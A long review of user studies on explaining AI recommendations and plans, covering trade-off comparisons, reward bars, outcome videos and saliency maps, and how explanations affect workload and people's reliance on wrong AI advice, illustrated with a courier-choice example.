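Some goals can't be partly met, so a user can't trade some of one for some of another. In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) tested explanations for plans with such goals. The user asks why a plan leaves out something they want, and the answer lists what they would have to give up to get it. For example, a parent who asks why they can't go shopping before sports is told that they would then be unable to take their child to music school.

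The answers come from minimal conflicts, which are sets of wishes that no plan can satisfy together but that become possible if any one is dropped. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match, when the cooking and the match both take place in the evening. Those two wishes form a minimal conflict, which the parent can resolve by giving up either one.

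In Eifler and colleagues' experiment, people repeatedly chose which wishes a plan had to satisfy and looked at the resulting plan. Each wish was worth a fixed number of points, and people who scored more points got a larger bonus. For each of three tasks, 50 people could ask for explanations and 50 could not.

| Task | Wishes | Minimal conflicts | Points with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family logistics | 13 | 25 | Significantly higher throughout |
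| Package transport | 15 | 37 | Significantly higher from 15 minutes on |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | No significant difference overall |

The rover task had the most conflicts and was probably the hardest to learn. On this task, people who had already used the tool for another task seemed to gain more from the explanations, but the difference was not significant. Users rated the explanations' helpfulness at about 6 out of 7 in all three tasks, so the ratings did not show that the benefit was uncertain in one of them.

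The comparison also favored the explanations somewhat. Eifler and colleagues excluded people who had access to explanations but never asked a question, and they could not apply the same filter to the group without explanations. People who ask questions may be more motivated and find better plans even without explanations. About half of the participants did all three tasks, so the three samples are not independent.

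Participants were building a plan for themselves rather than checking a finished recommendation. The system had no weights for their wishes, but it could still help by showing which ones conflicted.

### Do people trade as an additive score does?

Participants in both experiments were told how much each goal was worth and could find the correct answer by adding up those values. People might not weigh gains against losses this way in real decisions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* because they needed a realistic simulated user. Their benchmark, ReSHAPE, measures how well AI agents revise a request before planning. For instance, a traveler may ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but be happy with 3.3 if the meals are cheap. The simulated user scores trips additively and accepts or rejects plans based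 on the score.

Twenty students each read six descriptions of travelers and picked the plan that each traveler would choose. Plan A met the traveler's request. Plan B broke one of its conditions but offered something in return. In half of each student's cases, the traveler valued what Plan B offered. In the other half, the offer was a decoy, something the traveler's profile listed as unimportant.

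Students chose plan B in 42 of 60 cases when it offered something valuable and in 11 of 60 when it offered a decoy. Their individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time (95% confidence interval 66% to 85%). Most students agreed with the simulated user in 11 of the 12 versions, and they split evenly in the other. Because the students disagreed among themselves, no fixed set of answers could have matched more than 76% of their choices.

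The decoys are weak evidence for an additive score. Plan B was worse on something the traveler wanted and better on nothing that mattered, so students could reject it without adding anything up. The other cases are a better test, and there students rejected 30% of the trades that the simulated user accepted. They had all read the same profiles, so they disagreed about how to act on a traveler's priorities, not about what those priorities were. A customer could likewise agree with every weight a system shows and still reject the trade those weights lead to.

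Zhang and colleagues also argue that people discover which trade-offs they would accept only when they see concrete options. In simulations with Gemini 3.6 Flash, agents that showed plans outside the request revised the request more accurately than agents that asked about preferences (15.0 compared with 5.3 on a 100-point scale). But the agents that asked about preferences could not ask about trade-offs or exact limits, and no real customers took part. The simulations therefore suggest that showing alternatives works better than asking vague questions, but they did not test it against asking more specific ones.

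### Reasons for the difference

A list of gains and losses describes how two plans differ but not why. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, asked 20 people to explain such differences in their own words. Each person read about four planning problems and answered two questions about each, such as why a delivery takes longer with an unrefrigerated truck. (The meat would spoil after 21 minutes, so the truck has to visit the butcher first, by a longer road.)

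Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause, like the spoiling meat. The other 37 only described a difference, such as one plan having more steps. A statement like "B is $40 cheaper and takes 7 days longer" also only describes a difference, so it leaves out the cause that most of these people thought an explanation should include.

The cause can also be easier for a customer to check than the number. For example, it is easier to find out whether courier A's depot is open than to judge whether "2 days" is right.

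People often get causes wrong, however. Krarup and colleagues tested each detail that people had mentioned by removing it from the planning problem and comparing the resulting plans. Of the 265 details, 159 fully explained the difference and 48 had nothing to do with it. Several people blamed the time needed to switch on a satellite's second instrument, although the satellite could switch it on while doing something else. Software can run the same test before it offers a cause. A companion paper, *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026), uses the study's findings to speed up the search for causes.

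The study asked people to "explain why", which invites causes, and it did not test whether readers who receive causes make better judgments.

### Who chooses the alternative

A recommendation can look good or bad depending on what it appears next to. All of the following comparisons are accurate:

| Courier shown beside A | Advantages of A | Drawbacks of A |
|---|---|---|
| B ($20, 9 days, 1% risk) | 7 days sooner | $40 more |
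| C ($30, 8 days, 8% risk) | 6 days sooner, risk 7 percentage points lower | $30 more |
| A courier that charges $65 and takes 10 days (1% risk) | $5 cheaper, 8 days sooner | None |

A customer who would pay only $3 a day should choose B, but only the first comparison shows this. The last comparison makes A look like a bargain, so a company that earns more from courier A could mislead customers without saying anything false.

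Requiring alternatives to be Pareto-optimal rules out the last courier but not C, which is cheaper than A and faster than B. Yet in a weighted sum, A or B scores higher than C whatever the weights. This is because a customer who sent a quarter of their parcels with A and the rest with B would pay the same average price as with C, wait 7.25 days on average instead of 8, and have far less damage. Sukkerd and colleagues' method avoids C in this example because it looks for the best remaining option under the system's other weights. If those weights are wrong for the customer, though, the method may miss the courier that the customer would like best.

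Even strong alternatives may make the recommendation look better. B is cheaper than A and D is faster, so A looks like a sensible compromise. Nunes, Miles and colleagues (2012), in *A Study on Justifications for Choices*, cite earlier research showing that people tend to avoid extremes. When they asked 100 people to choose one of five New York hotels, 71 picked one of two mid-range options and 22 picked the cheapest or the most expensive. Many of the 71 may have wanted a mid-range hotel anyway, so the study doesn't show how much the extremes influenced them.

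The participants then explained why they had chosen one hotel and rejected the others. They usually compared a rejected hotel with the one they had chosen, and 92% mentioned price. Nunes and colleagues therefore recommend that automated explanations focus on the chosen option, mention only the decisive criteria and treat cost separately from other attributes. But they had asked participants for reasons good enough to convince a friend, so their advice may be better for persuading users than for helping them check a recommendation.

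Another approach is to show the option the person would probably have chosen without help. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this with 628 people who had to recommend exercises. One group had no AI, and another saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice. Three more groups saw the AI's choice compared with either the answer a model expected from an average person, a random answer, or the participant's own first answer.

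Buçinca and colleagues found that comparisons with the expected answer improved people's skill at the task more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. These comparisons were better than comparisons with a random answer, but the difference was only marginally significant. Comparisons with people's own first answers made no significant difference to learning or accuracy, but participants who saw them felt less competent and less autonomous. The study did not test alternatives chosen to make the AI look good, and an improvement in skill doesn't show that people would notice if alternatives were chosen that way.

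Users can also choose the comparison themselves, as they did in Eifler and colleagues' experiment, so that a company with an interest in the outcome doesn't choose it for them. But they may not know what to ask. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, laypeople struggled to come up with questions and asked only a narrow range of them. The researchers then had a language model suggest questions, but this gives whoever designs the suggestions some influence over which alternatives people consider.

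## Showing contributions and outcomes together without overloading people

Once someone has picked the alternative, the designer has to decide what to show about it. For couriers A and B, one display can hold both the projected outcomes and the contributions:

```
Courier A compared with courier B (total +0.02)
Delivery time   7 days sooner   +0.14  ███████
Price           $40 more        −0.12  ██████
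Damage risk     no difference    0
```

This display lets a customer check whether an error in a projected outcome would change the recommendation. Arriving 7 days sooner earns courier A 0.14 points, so each day is worth 0.02. A customer who thinks A will take 4 days instead of 2 can work out that it would arrive only 5 days sooner, which is worth 0.10 points. That is less than the 0.12 that A loses on price, so B would be the better choice even under the system's own scoring. The customer needs the outcomes to see the 2-day estimate and the bars to tell whether correcting it changes the recommendation.

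Readers can also work out the system's exchange rates, such as $6.67 for a day, because the example's scales are linear. They can do this only for attributes on which the couriers differ. Damage risk, on which they don't differ, has no bar, so readers can't work out its weight.

The drawback is that people have more to read and more arithmetic to do. Three rows are manageable, but a display of three options with ten attributes each has 60 entries if it shows an outcome and a bar for every attribute.

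### Outcome videos, reward bars, or both

Amitai and colleagues tested such a combination in their two 2023 highway studies. They made outcome videos by taking a moment from a simulated car's drive, forcing the car to take its second-best action, and letting it drive as usual for a few more steps. Viewers saw the car's actual path in green and the alternative as a red rectangle moving away from it.

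The software picked the moments from 200 simulated drives. It looked for moments when the choice of action made a large difference to V, the agent's own estimate of future reward:

importance = |V(end of actual path) − V(end of alternative path)|

Participants judged the priorities of three cars after seeing four such moments for each car. In the first study, each of the 115 participants saw only one kind of display. In the second, each of the 49 participants saw a different kind of display for each car.

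| Display | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 | Satisfaction (1–7), study 1 | Satisfaction (1–7), study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips without explanation | 31% | not tested | 5.40 | not tested |
| Outcome videos | 42% | 40% | 4.90 | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Both | 64% | 63% | 5.29 | 5.04 |

In both studies, people with the combined display were significantly more accurate than people with either part alone. The videos and the bars did not differ significantly, and no display had a significant effect on satisfaction or confidence.

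Participants scored below 50% with either the videos or the bars, which Amitai and colleagues describe as better than random guessing. This makes sense if participants had a third option, that the car cared equally about both goals, as they did in Septon and colleagues' experiments with reward bars.

Compared with plain clips, the videos added 11 percentage points, the bars 14 and the combination 33. The combined gain is 8 points more than the sum of the separate gains, but with about 30 people per group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

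Showing the bars and the video together helped most with the car that was rewarded most for keeping to the right-hand lane. This car tended to change lanes and keep right together, so a video of it moving into the right-hand lane could fit a reward for either. The bars can distinguish the two rewards, while the video shows how the car acts on them.

Part of the gain may come from being able to compare bars for two actions. According to the description of the displays, the combined version showed bars for both the chosen action and the alternative, while the bars-only version showed them just for the chosen action. The combined version also added a video, so the studies can't separate the effect of the video from that of the comparison.

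The results also depended on which moments people saw. Amitai and colleagues repeated the study with moments picked at random from the car's ordinary driving. When the moments were informative, all the displays helped and none was significantly better than the others. When they were uninformative, people with only videos or only bars did worse than chance, while people with both still did better. So combining the two may help most when the moments are uninformative.

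Many participants still disliked the combination. In the second study, where people could compare the displays, 28 of the 49 (57%) ranked the videos first and 26 (53%) ranked the combination last. Amitai and colleagues suspect the combination caused mental overload, and one participant called it too confusing, but neither study measured workload.

The second study also always showed the combination last, after people had seen each part separately. By then they had more practice, which could raise their accuracy, and were probably more tired, which could lower their opinion of the display. The first study did not have this problem and found nearly the same accuracy, so the accuracy result is fairly reliable. The ranking is less reliable because it comes only from the second study.

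### Reward bars with saliency maps

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, the 2019 game experiment, measured some of the drawbacks that the highway studies did not. Its 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, watched an agent that had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decisions. Each time, they guessed the agent's target, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

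To make a saliency map, the software changes one property of an object, for example by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy. It then measures how much the predicted reward changes and colors the object more brightly if the change is large. Each reward bar had five maps. With six kinds of reward and four possible targets, a participant could have up to 24 bars and 120 maps to study for one decision.

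After the last decision, participants described in writing how the agent made its choices. The researchers scored the descriptions on four basic concepts, adding or deducting small amounts for details. Only the group with both bars and maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). When the researchers combined the groups, people who had seen bars scored higher than people who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps was suggestive (p = 0.086).

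People seem to have learned different things from the bars and the maps. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent tried to maximize its score, 36 had seen bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps.

The bars also showed a mistake in the agent's predictions. The agent predicted heavy penalties for hurting its allies even when it was considering many of its attacks on enemies. It had learned these predictions during training, when it sometimes attacked allies at random, and it kept them after the random attacks stopped. Eight participants pointed this out. All eight had seen the bars, and they made up about one in eight of the people who had.

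At three of the 14 decisions, however, the group with both displays was the worst at guessing the agent's next target and the control group was the best. At one of these decisions, a control participant reasoned correctly that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both displays considered the agent's own health, then which objects were friends, then a preference for healthier enemies, and guessed wrong.

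These three decisions are fairly weak evidence, because chance could have produced them. If the four groups were equally good at guessing, each decision would have a one in twelve chance of ranking these two groups at opposite ends in the order seen here. The chance of this happening in three or more of the 14 decisions would be about one in ten. Extra information helped with other decisions. At one, everyone who saw only bars guessed wrong, apparently because they needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

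The evidence on time is stronger. At every decision, showing both displays added more time, relative to the control group, than the bars alone and the maps alone added combined. People probably spent the additional time working out how the bars and maps related to each other. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. The group with both displays ran out of time on 17 decisions (about 4%), compared with 10 (less than 1%) for the other three groups combined.

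### Why both results can be right

The two experiments agree where they measured similar things. The group that saw the fullest display did best at judging a car's priorities in one experiment and at describing how an agent makes decisions in the other. Judging priorities is closer to describing decisions than to predicting an agent's next move. Amitai and colleagues did not ask participants to predict what the cars would do.

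Prediction was also harder in the game because participants had to guess before they saw an explanation of the current decision. They had to remember what they had learned from earlier explanations and apply it to a new map. In the highway task, participants could go back to the explanations while answering.

The extra material also differed. An outcome video shows what happens after the actions the bars describe, so it gives the bars a concrete meaning. A saliency map adds new information by showing which parts of the game affected a bar, and the maps give people five more pictures to look at.

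Finally, Amitai and colleagues did not report how long people took. Their participants may have slowed down as much as those in the game did, which would fit the combination's low ranking. A display can help people understand a system and still tire them out.

### Experiments that included the weights

Neither experiment had a group that saw only the weights. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, planned one that would. They wanted to compare six ways to explain what an agent is trying to achieve:

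- all the features that earn or lose it reward, with their weights
- a selection of those features, with their weights
- broader features made by combining several others, with their weights ("abstractions")
- demonstrations of its best and worst behavior
- short examples of its behavior at important moments
- reward decomposition at important moments

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports the resulting experiments, which support showing weights more strongly than most of the evidence so far. Giving people the reward information directly was effective whether there were few features or many. Abstractions supported understanding better than every other approach except the direct one.

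With the direct approach, full or nearly full reward information was associated with higher workload. Abstractions were associated with lower workload and better ratings when there were many features.

This is the closest the experiments come to comparing a bare list of weights with contributions. But each of the six planned formats was a separate display, and none combined reward bars with projected outcomes. The list of weights also had an advantage in two of the four tests Sanneman and Shah planned, because it contains the answers. One asked people to describe what mattered to the agent, and the other asked them to pick the relevant features and give each a weight. The remaining two tests, picking the agent's best path and demonstrating one, require people to turn weights into actions.

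The results therefore support using weights to explain a system's priorities. They don't show that weights help people judge a recommendation, which also depends on forecasts that the weights leave out.

### How much effort detail costs

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) tried to measure more exactly how much workload detail adds in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. In one experiment, each square of a 5-by-5 grid had a reward between −1 and 1. The explanation was a colored map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions, and a person could treat all the squares in a region as having the same reward.

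A designer can calculate the complexity and distortion of such a map. Complexity is the number of bits of information that a square's color gives about which square it is. A map with a single color gives 0 bits, two equal regions give 1 bit, and eight equal regions give 3. Distortion is the average squared error when someone guesses each square's reward from its color. If a region contains two squares with rewards of 0.2 and 0.4, the best guess is 0.3, and the squared error for each square is 0.01.

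The information bottleneck, a method from information theory, looks for the groupings Z that maximize

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

Here I(Y; Z) is how much information the groups give about the reward Y, I(X; Z) is the complexity, and β sets the penalty for complexity. A higher β gives fewer, larger groups. The researchers also made maps that grouped squares badly, for example into vertical strips regardless of reward. These were no more complex than the good maps but had more distortion.

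They measured workload with the NASA-TLX and understanding with two tests. In one, people ranked features by importance. The score is the number of pairs ordered the same way in the true ranking and the person's, divided by the number of different orderings that appear in either. In the other, people chose a path, which scored

1 − (best possible reward − reward of the chosen path) / (best possible reward − worst possible reward)

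The two scores can differ. In the courier example, a customer might correctly rank damage risk above price and price above time. Since A and B are equally safe, they pick the cheaper one, B. Their ranking scores 1, but their choice scores 1 − (0.75 − 0.73) / (0.75 − 0.37) = 0.95, with courier C as the worst option. Another customer might wrongly rank time above price and so pick A. Their ranking shares two of its three pairs with the true one and scores 2/4, or 0.5, but their choice scores 1.

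A second experiment used colors whose rewards depended on how much blue they contained. Each experiment's analysis included about 45 people. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Task | Complexity and workload | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | 0.53 | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Grid, rewards that fade with distance | 0.23 (not significant) | −0.97 | −0.63 |
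| Colors, smoothly changing rewards | 0.24 (not significant) | −0.47 | Not significant |
| Colors, rewards that jump | 0.18 (not significant) | −0.40 | Not significant |

When Sanneman and colleagues pooled the two tasks in each experiment, more complex maps were associated with significantly higher workload. But this link was weaker than the one between distortion and understanding. The link with understanding is partly automatic, because nobody can rank two squares that have the same color on the map. Still, the results suggest that carelessly simplifying a display may greatly reduce people's understanding while saving them only a little effort.

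The layout may also have mattered. In the grid experiment, the map covered the squares people had to cross. In the color experiment, people had to read a separate chart and apply it to the path in front of them, which may be why distortion had no clear effect on their paths. For the same reason, "7 days sooner" and its bar of 0.14 points are probably easier to use on one line than on two screens.

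### The same advice as bars, rules or sentences

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, found little benefit from keeping the same facts and presenting them in a way meant to be easier to follow. They asked 213 people to adjust an imaginary egg-cooking machine with six settings, such as the mass of the egg and the altitude, until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. An AI system suggested starting values that were slightly off.

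Participants first cooked three eggs without an explanation, with up to five attempts at each. They then cooked three more with an explanation in the form of a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text. All three formats contained nearly the same information, including advice on which settings to leave alone and which to adjust.

| NASA-TLX rating (0–100) | Without explanation | With explanation |
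|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Effort | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Frustration | 49.3 | 41.6 |

The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. Mental demand and effort fell significantly, but the overall workload score did not change significantly. The three formats did not differ in success, number of attempts or workload. Average mental demand was 59.4 with rules, 59.6 with bars and 56.8 with text.

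People had practiced on three eggs before they saw any explanation, so some of the improvement may be due to experience. The comparison between formats does not have this problem, because all groups followed the same order. But with 71 people per format and ratings that varied this much, the study was likely to detect a difference in mental demand only if it was about 13 points or more.

Chakraborty and colleagues also did not measure how long people took, and the drawback in the game experiment was that people took longer. Their result is encouraging for designers who can't decide between a chart and a sentence, but it does not show that a chart and a sentence with different information are as easy to use together as either is alone.

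### Showing fewer factors

Showing fewer features is the most obvious way to simplify a display, but an agent with twelve goals doesn't become simpler when its display mentions only three. In the 2022 experiments on reward explanations, more features were associated with higher workload and poorer understanding, but those features were part of the reward function itself. The apartment-price experiments also varied the model itself, and people could predict the model that used two features much more easily than the one that used eight.

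Combining features loses less information than dropping them, provided that the combination makes sense to the user. In a courier recommendation, a designer could safely add a fuel surcharge and a handling fee to the price, because customers pay the total. Combining damage risk and delivery time into a factor called "service quality" would be a mistake. Courier A would score 0.14 points higher than courier B on this factor, and many customers would conclude that A was safer, although the two are equally safe.

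Sanneman (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *Transparent Value Alignment*, based on a series of experiments, some of which had people do several tasks at once. Giving people complete information about an agent's goals increased their workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but they had to suit the task, the situation and the user.

Another option is to point out only the factor that needs attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tested this with people who corrected a robot by guiding it through the right movements by hand. When explanations referred to particular features, people gave demonstrations that let the robot learn better goals, as long as the learning method accounted for which demonstrations were responses to an explanation.

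Workload did not drop as expected. The paper suggests this is because everyone made the same kind of movement the same number of times, with or without an explanation. People might have needed fewer demonstrations if they could have stopped when they were satisfied, but the experiment did not allow that.

For the couriers, the equivalent is a line such as "This recommendation depends on A arriving within 3 days." It takes a few seconds to read and directs the customer to the forecast that matters most. The system can calculate the limit because the couriers tie at 3 days. A customer who wants to know why would still need a longer display.

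### Details on request

A layered display starts with a little information and lets people open more. For the couriers, the first layer could show the differences in days and dollars, the next could add the bars, and the last could list the weights with the endpoints of their scales. Outcomes belong in the first layer because customers can dispute them without learning how the score works.

Both experiments on combined displays led their researchers to suggest giving users some control over what they see. Amitai and colleagues propose revealing the information in steps and letting users control how much they see at once. The game experiment supports explanations on demand, because at four of the 14 decisions at least 75% of the control group guessed correctly without any explanation. Making everyone read an explanation at those decisions would waste most people's time, although those who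 guessed wrong might still want one.

Neither team tested a layered version. In the hotel experiment described earlier, hardly anyone who read a text opened the page with more detail. Putting detail in a layer that nobody opens reduces workload but doesn't help anyone to check. A customer who believes that courier A takes 2 days has no particular reason to ask for the bars.

The system could open the details automatically when they are likely to matter. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* gives some support for this from an experiment in which people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI agent. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the most advanced explanations helped especially in those cases.

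With couriers, the score gap is a rough guide to when to show the details. Courier A beats C by 0.38 points, so a day's delay doesn't affect the choice and a short explanation is usually enough. A beats B by only 0.02, so even a short delay matters. But this rule has the same weakness as any uncertainty display. If a wrong forecast makes A look far better than it is, the system will classify the choice as easy and keep the details hidden.

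### Matching the display to the user

People may have different questions about the same system. A customer who sends one parcel a year mainly needs to know when it will arrive and what it will cost. A dispatcher who books hundreds could learn how many points a day is worth and then read the bars at a glance. The engineer who maintains the system needs the weights and scales, because an error in them affects every recommendation. Sanneman's thesis proposes working out what each role requires before choosing an explanation, and considering what else the person has to do at the time.

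Users don't always prefer the display that informs them best. On the highway, where the displays carried different information, more than half of the participants ranked the outcome videos first, although people identified the cars' priorities correctly only 40% of the time with the videos and 63% of the time with the combination. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend following users' preferences, which is simpler and did no harm with the egg cooker, where every format carried nearly the same information and worked equally well.

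## Whether people catch wrong recommendations

People can understand a system well and still accept its bad advice. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw two coefficients were the best at predicting the model's estimates, yet they corrected its worst error less than people who saw none. Understanding a system helps a person predict its recommendations, but to reject a bad one, the person also has to notice that it is wrong and be confident enough to overrule it.

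### Four possible responses to advice

Over-reliance and under-reliance are two of the four possible outcomes.

| | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance (over-reliance) |
| Person rejects it | Wrong rejection (under-reliance) | Correct rejection |

Overall accuracy counts both correct acceptances and correct rejections, so people who behave very differently can have the same accuracy. Suppose a system picks one of two couriers for each of 100 parcels and is right 75 times.

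| | Correct acceptances | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | Correct rejections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who accepts everything | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75% |
| Customer who checks | 60 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 75% |

The first customer catches none of the 25 errors, and the second catches 15. If an explanation led the second customer to behave like the first, over-reliance would rise from 40% to 100% while accuracy stayed the same.

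When there are more than two options, someone who catches an error can still make a bad decision. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time and two people who can always tell when it is. Both reject every wrong answer and solve those problems themselves. The person who can solve 80% of problems alone gets 82% right overall, and the person who can solve 50% alone gets 55%.

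### Bars and examples when the AI is wrong

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 26 participants judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions an online biography described. They answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again with an AI's prediction and an explanation. The AI was right on 10 of the 16.

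For half of the questions, the explanation showed each feature's contribution, as bars in the income task and highlighted words in the biography task. For the other half, it showed two similar people from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The percentages below pool the two tasks and come from the published counts.

| Right answers | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
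|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70% | 44% | 61% |
| With contributions | 88% | 21% | 62.5% |
| With examples | 88% | 44% | 71% |

People who saw the score contributions did much better than before when the AI was right but only half as well when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. At 62.5%, it was exactly what they would have got by accepting every prediction.

The drop on wrong predictions was significant for biographies (p < 0.01) but only marginally so for incomes (p = 0.09). The experiment also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so the predictions themselves may have caused part of the drop.

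Participants thought aloud, which gives some idea of why the examples did better. People who were unsure of their own answer often went along with the AI if its bars looked reasonable, and one said the highlighted words made them "think less". The examples sometimes gave participants reason to doubt the AI. In 23 of the 78 cases with a wrong prediction, the AI had also been wrong about both of the similar people, and participants got 20 of these right. They got only 14 of the other 55 right (25%), close to the 21% for score contributions.

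Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from seeing the AI's record on similar cases. However, the study was small and most participants had experience with machine learning. Thinking aloud may also have made them more careful than usual.

### Examples without the true answers

A larger experiment left out that record and got the opposite result. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photos, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion, which was right for seven of the photos. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw highlights on the parts of the photo that influenced the suggestion, two similar photos from the training data, or both. The similar photos came without the true species or the AI's predictions.

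| Shown with the suggestion | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photos | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Final accuracy hardly varied between groups, but people who saw similar photos, with or without highlights, abandoned correct answers more often than people who saw no explanation (95% confidence interval for the difference: 1 to 25 percentage points). People who saw similar photos also accepted correct advice more often than people who saw only highlights.

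Participants then guessed the AI's suggestion for four new photos from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both similar photos matched its suggestion, people shown similar photos guessed that suggestion correctly 34 percentage points more often than people shown highlights. Similar photos therefore helped people predict the AI's mistakes, but also made people more likely to accept them.

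This test of understanding was easy, because two photos of the same species nearly reveal the answer. Casolin and colleagues question whether it measures understanding at all, since people could work out what the AI would suggest without knowing why. But the result makes sense, because two photos that look like the bird are good evidence for the AI's answer even when that answer is wrong. Knowledge of birds may not help much. In an earlier study that Casolin and colleagues describe, examples of this kind misled experts more easily.

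### When checking takes less effort than the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. A person who receives advice can do the task alone, check the advice, or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes no effort but leads to an error when the advice is wrong. People weigh the effort of each approach, not necessarily consciously, against what they expect to gain from it. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, the explanation gives them no new reason to check.

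Five studies tested this account with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI, usually set to be right 80% of the time, suggested an exit and highlighted a path to it from the start as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| What people had | Over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted path in a small or medium maze | No clear difference from the suggestion alone |
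| Highlighted path in a large maze | Lower than with the suggestion alone |
| The path as written directions ("left, up, right") | No clear difference from the suggestion alone |
| A path that turned blue after crossing a wall, in a large maze | 0% |
| A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Lower |

The highlighted path helped when the maze was hard to solve but the path was still easy to follow. The written directions contained the same path, but people had to trace it through the maze step by step, which removed the benefit. Only 15 people saw the blue path, so the 0% figure is imprecise.

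In the last study, people could accept lower pay to get an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues compare their highlighted path to showing how a chess game would continue after a suggested move, which makes it closer to a projected outcome than to a weight or a contribution. But unlike a wrong delivery forecast, every wrong path contained a visible mistake, such as passing through a wall, that people could find by checking the path against the maze on the screen.

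### The cost of checking a courier

These studies did not compare weights, contributions and outcomes, so applying the account to those formats is an inference.

The value of checking a recommendation depends on how much a wrong one loses. If courier A takes 4 days instead of 2, choosing it over B loses 0.02 points, or $6.67 at the system's own rates. If one recommendation in five were wrong by this much, a check that caught every error would save an average of $1.33 per parcel, and few people would spend five minutes checking to save that. If a strike delays A until day 9, the customer has paid $40 extra for no benefit, and at the same error rate the average saving would be $8.

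The formats also differ in how much work they take to check. Checking a recommendation with a weight table takes more work than comparing the couriers directly. With score contributions, the customer first has to convert points back into days. A customer who already knows about the strike can check a projected outcome with almost no effort, but anyone else might need to make a phone call.

If the account is right, projected outcomes should reduce over-reliance most when the choice is hard to make alone but the forecast is easy to check, as for a dispatcher who has to plan 50 deliveries and knows which depots are closed. The benefit should be smaller for someone choosing between two couriers for a single parcel, because they can compare the couriers without advice.

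### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation can help a person and an AI do better together than either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer isn't enough, because an AI can reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason or a right answer for a bad one. They mention that the weights of a large linear model may give some insight into a decision but are impractical for verifying it.

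Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments to support this. In 24 of them, they judge that the explanation did not allow verification. In 21 of those 24, people and AI together did not outperform whichever did better alone. In the other three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's predictions and confidence, without an explanation. In all five cases where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgments after the results were published.

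The maze study, one of the five, supports the theory but also shows that verifying an answer has to be easy enough, not just possible. People could have verified the written directions, but doing so was too much work. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree that depends partly on effort.

The examples in the income and biography tasks are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's theory. Looking at two similar people can't verify a person's income, yet participants who saw examples got 71% right, compared with 61% for people working alone and 62.5% for the AI. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes expose an obvious flaw in the AI, and two wrong predictions about similar people might count as such a flaw. But if every useful warning counts as partial verification, it is hard to say what result would refute the theory.

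Their argument also helps explain why showing alternatives matters. They imagine people trying to work out which of a maze's three exits has the shortest path. They predict that showing a path to the recommended exit would not help people much, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would. They did not test this prediction, but it fits the robot-route experiment, in which people who saw only the recommended route's outcomes accepted wrong routes about twice as often as people who also saw alternatives.

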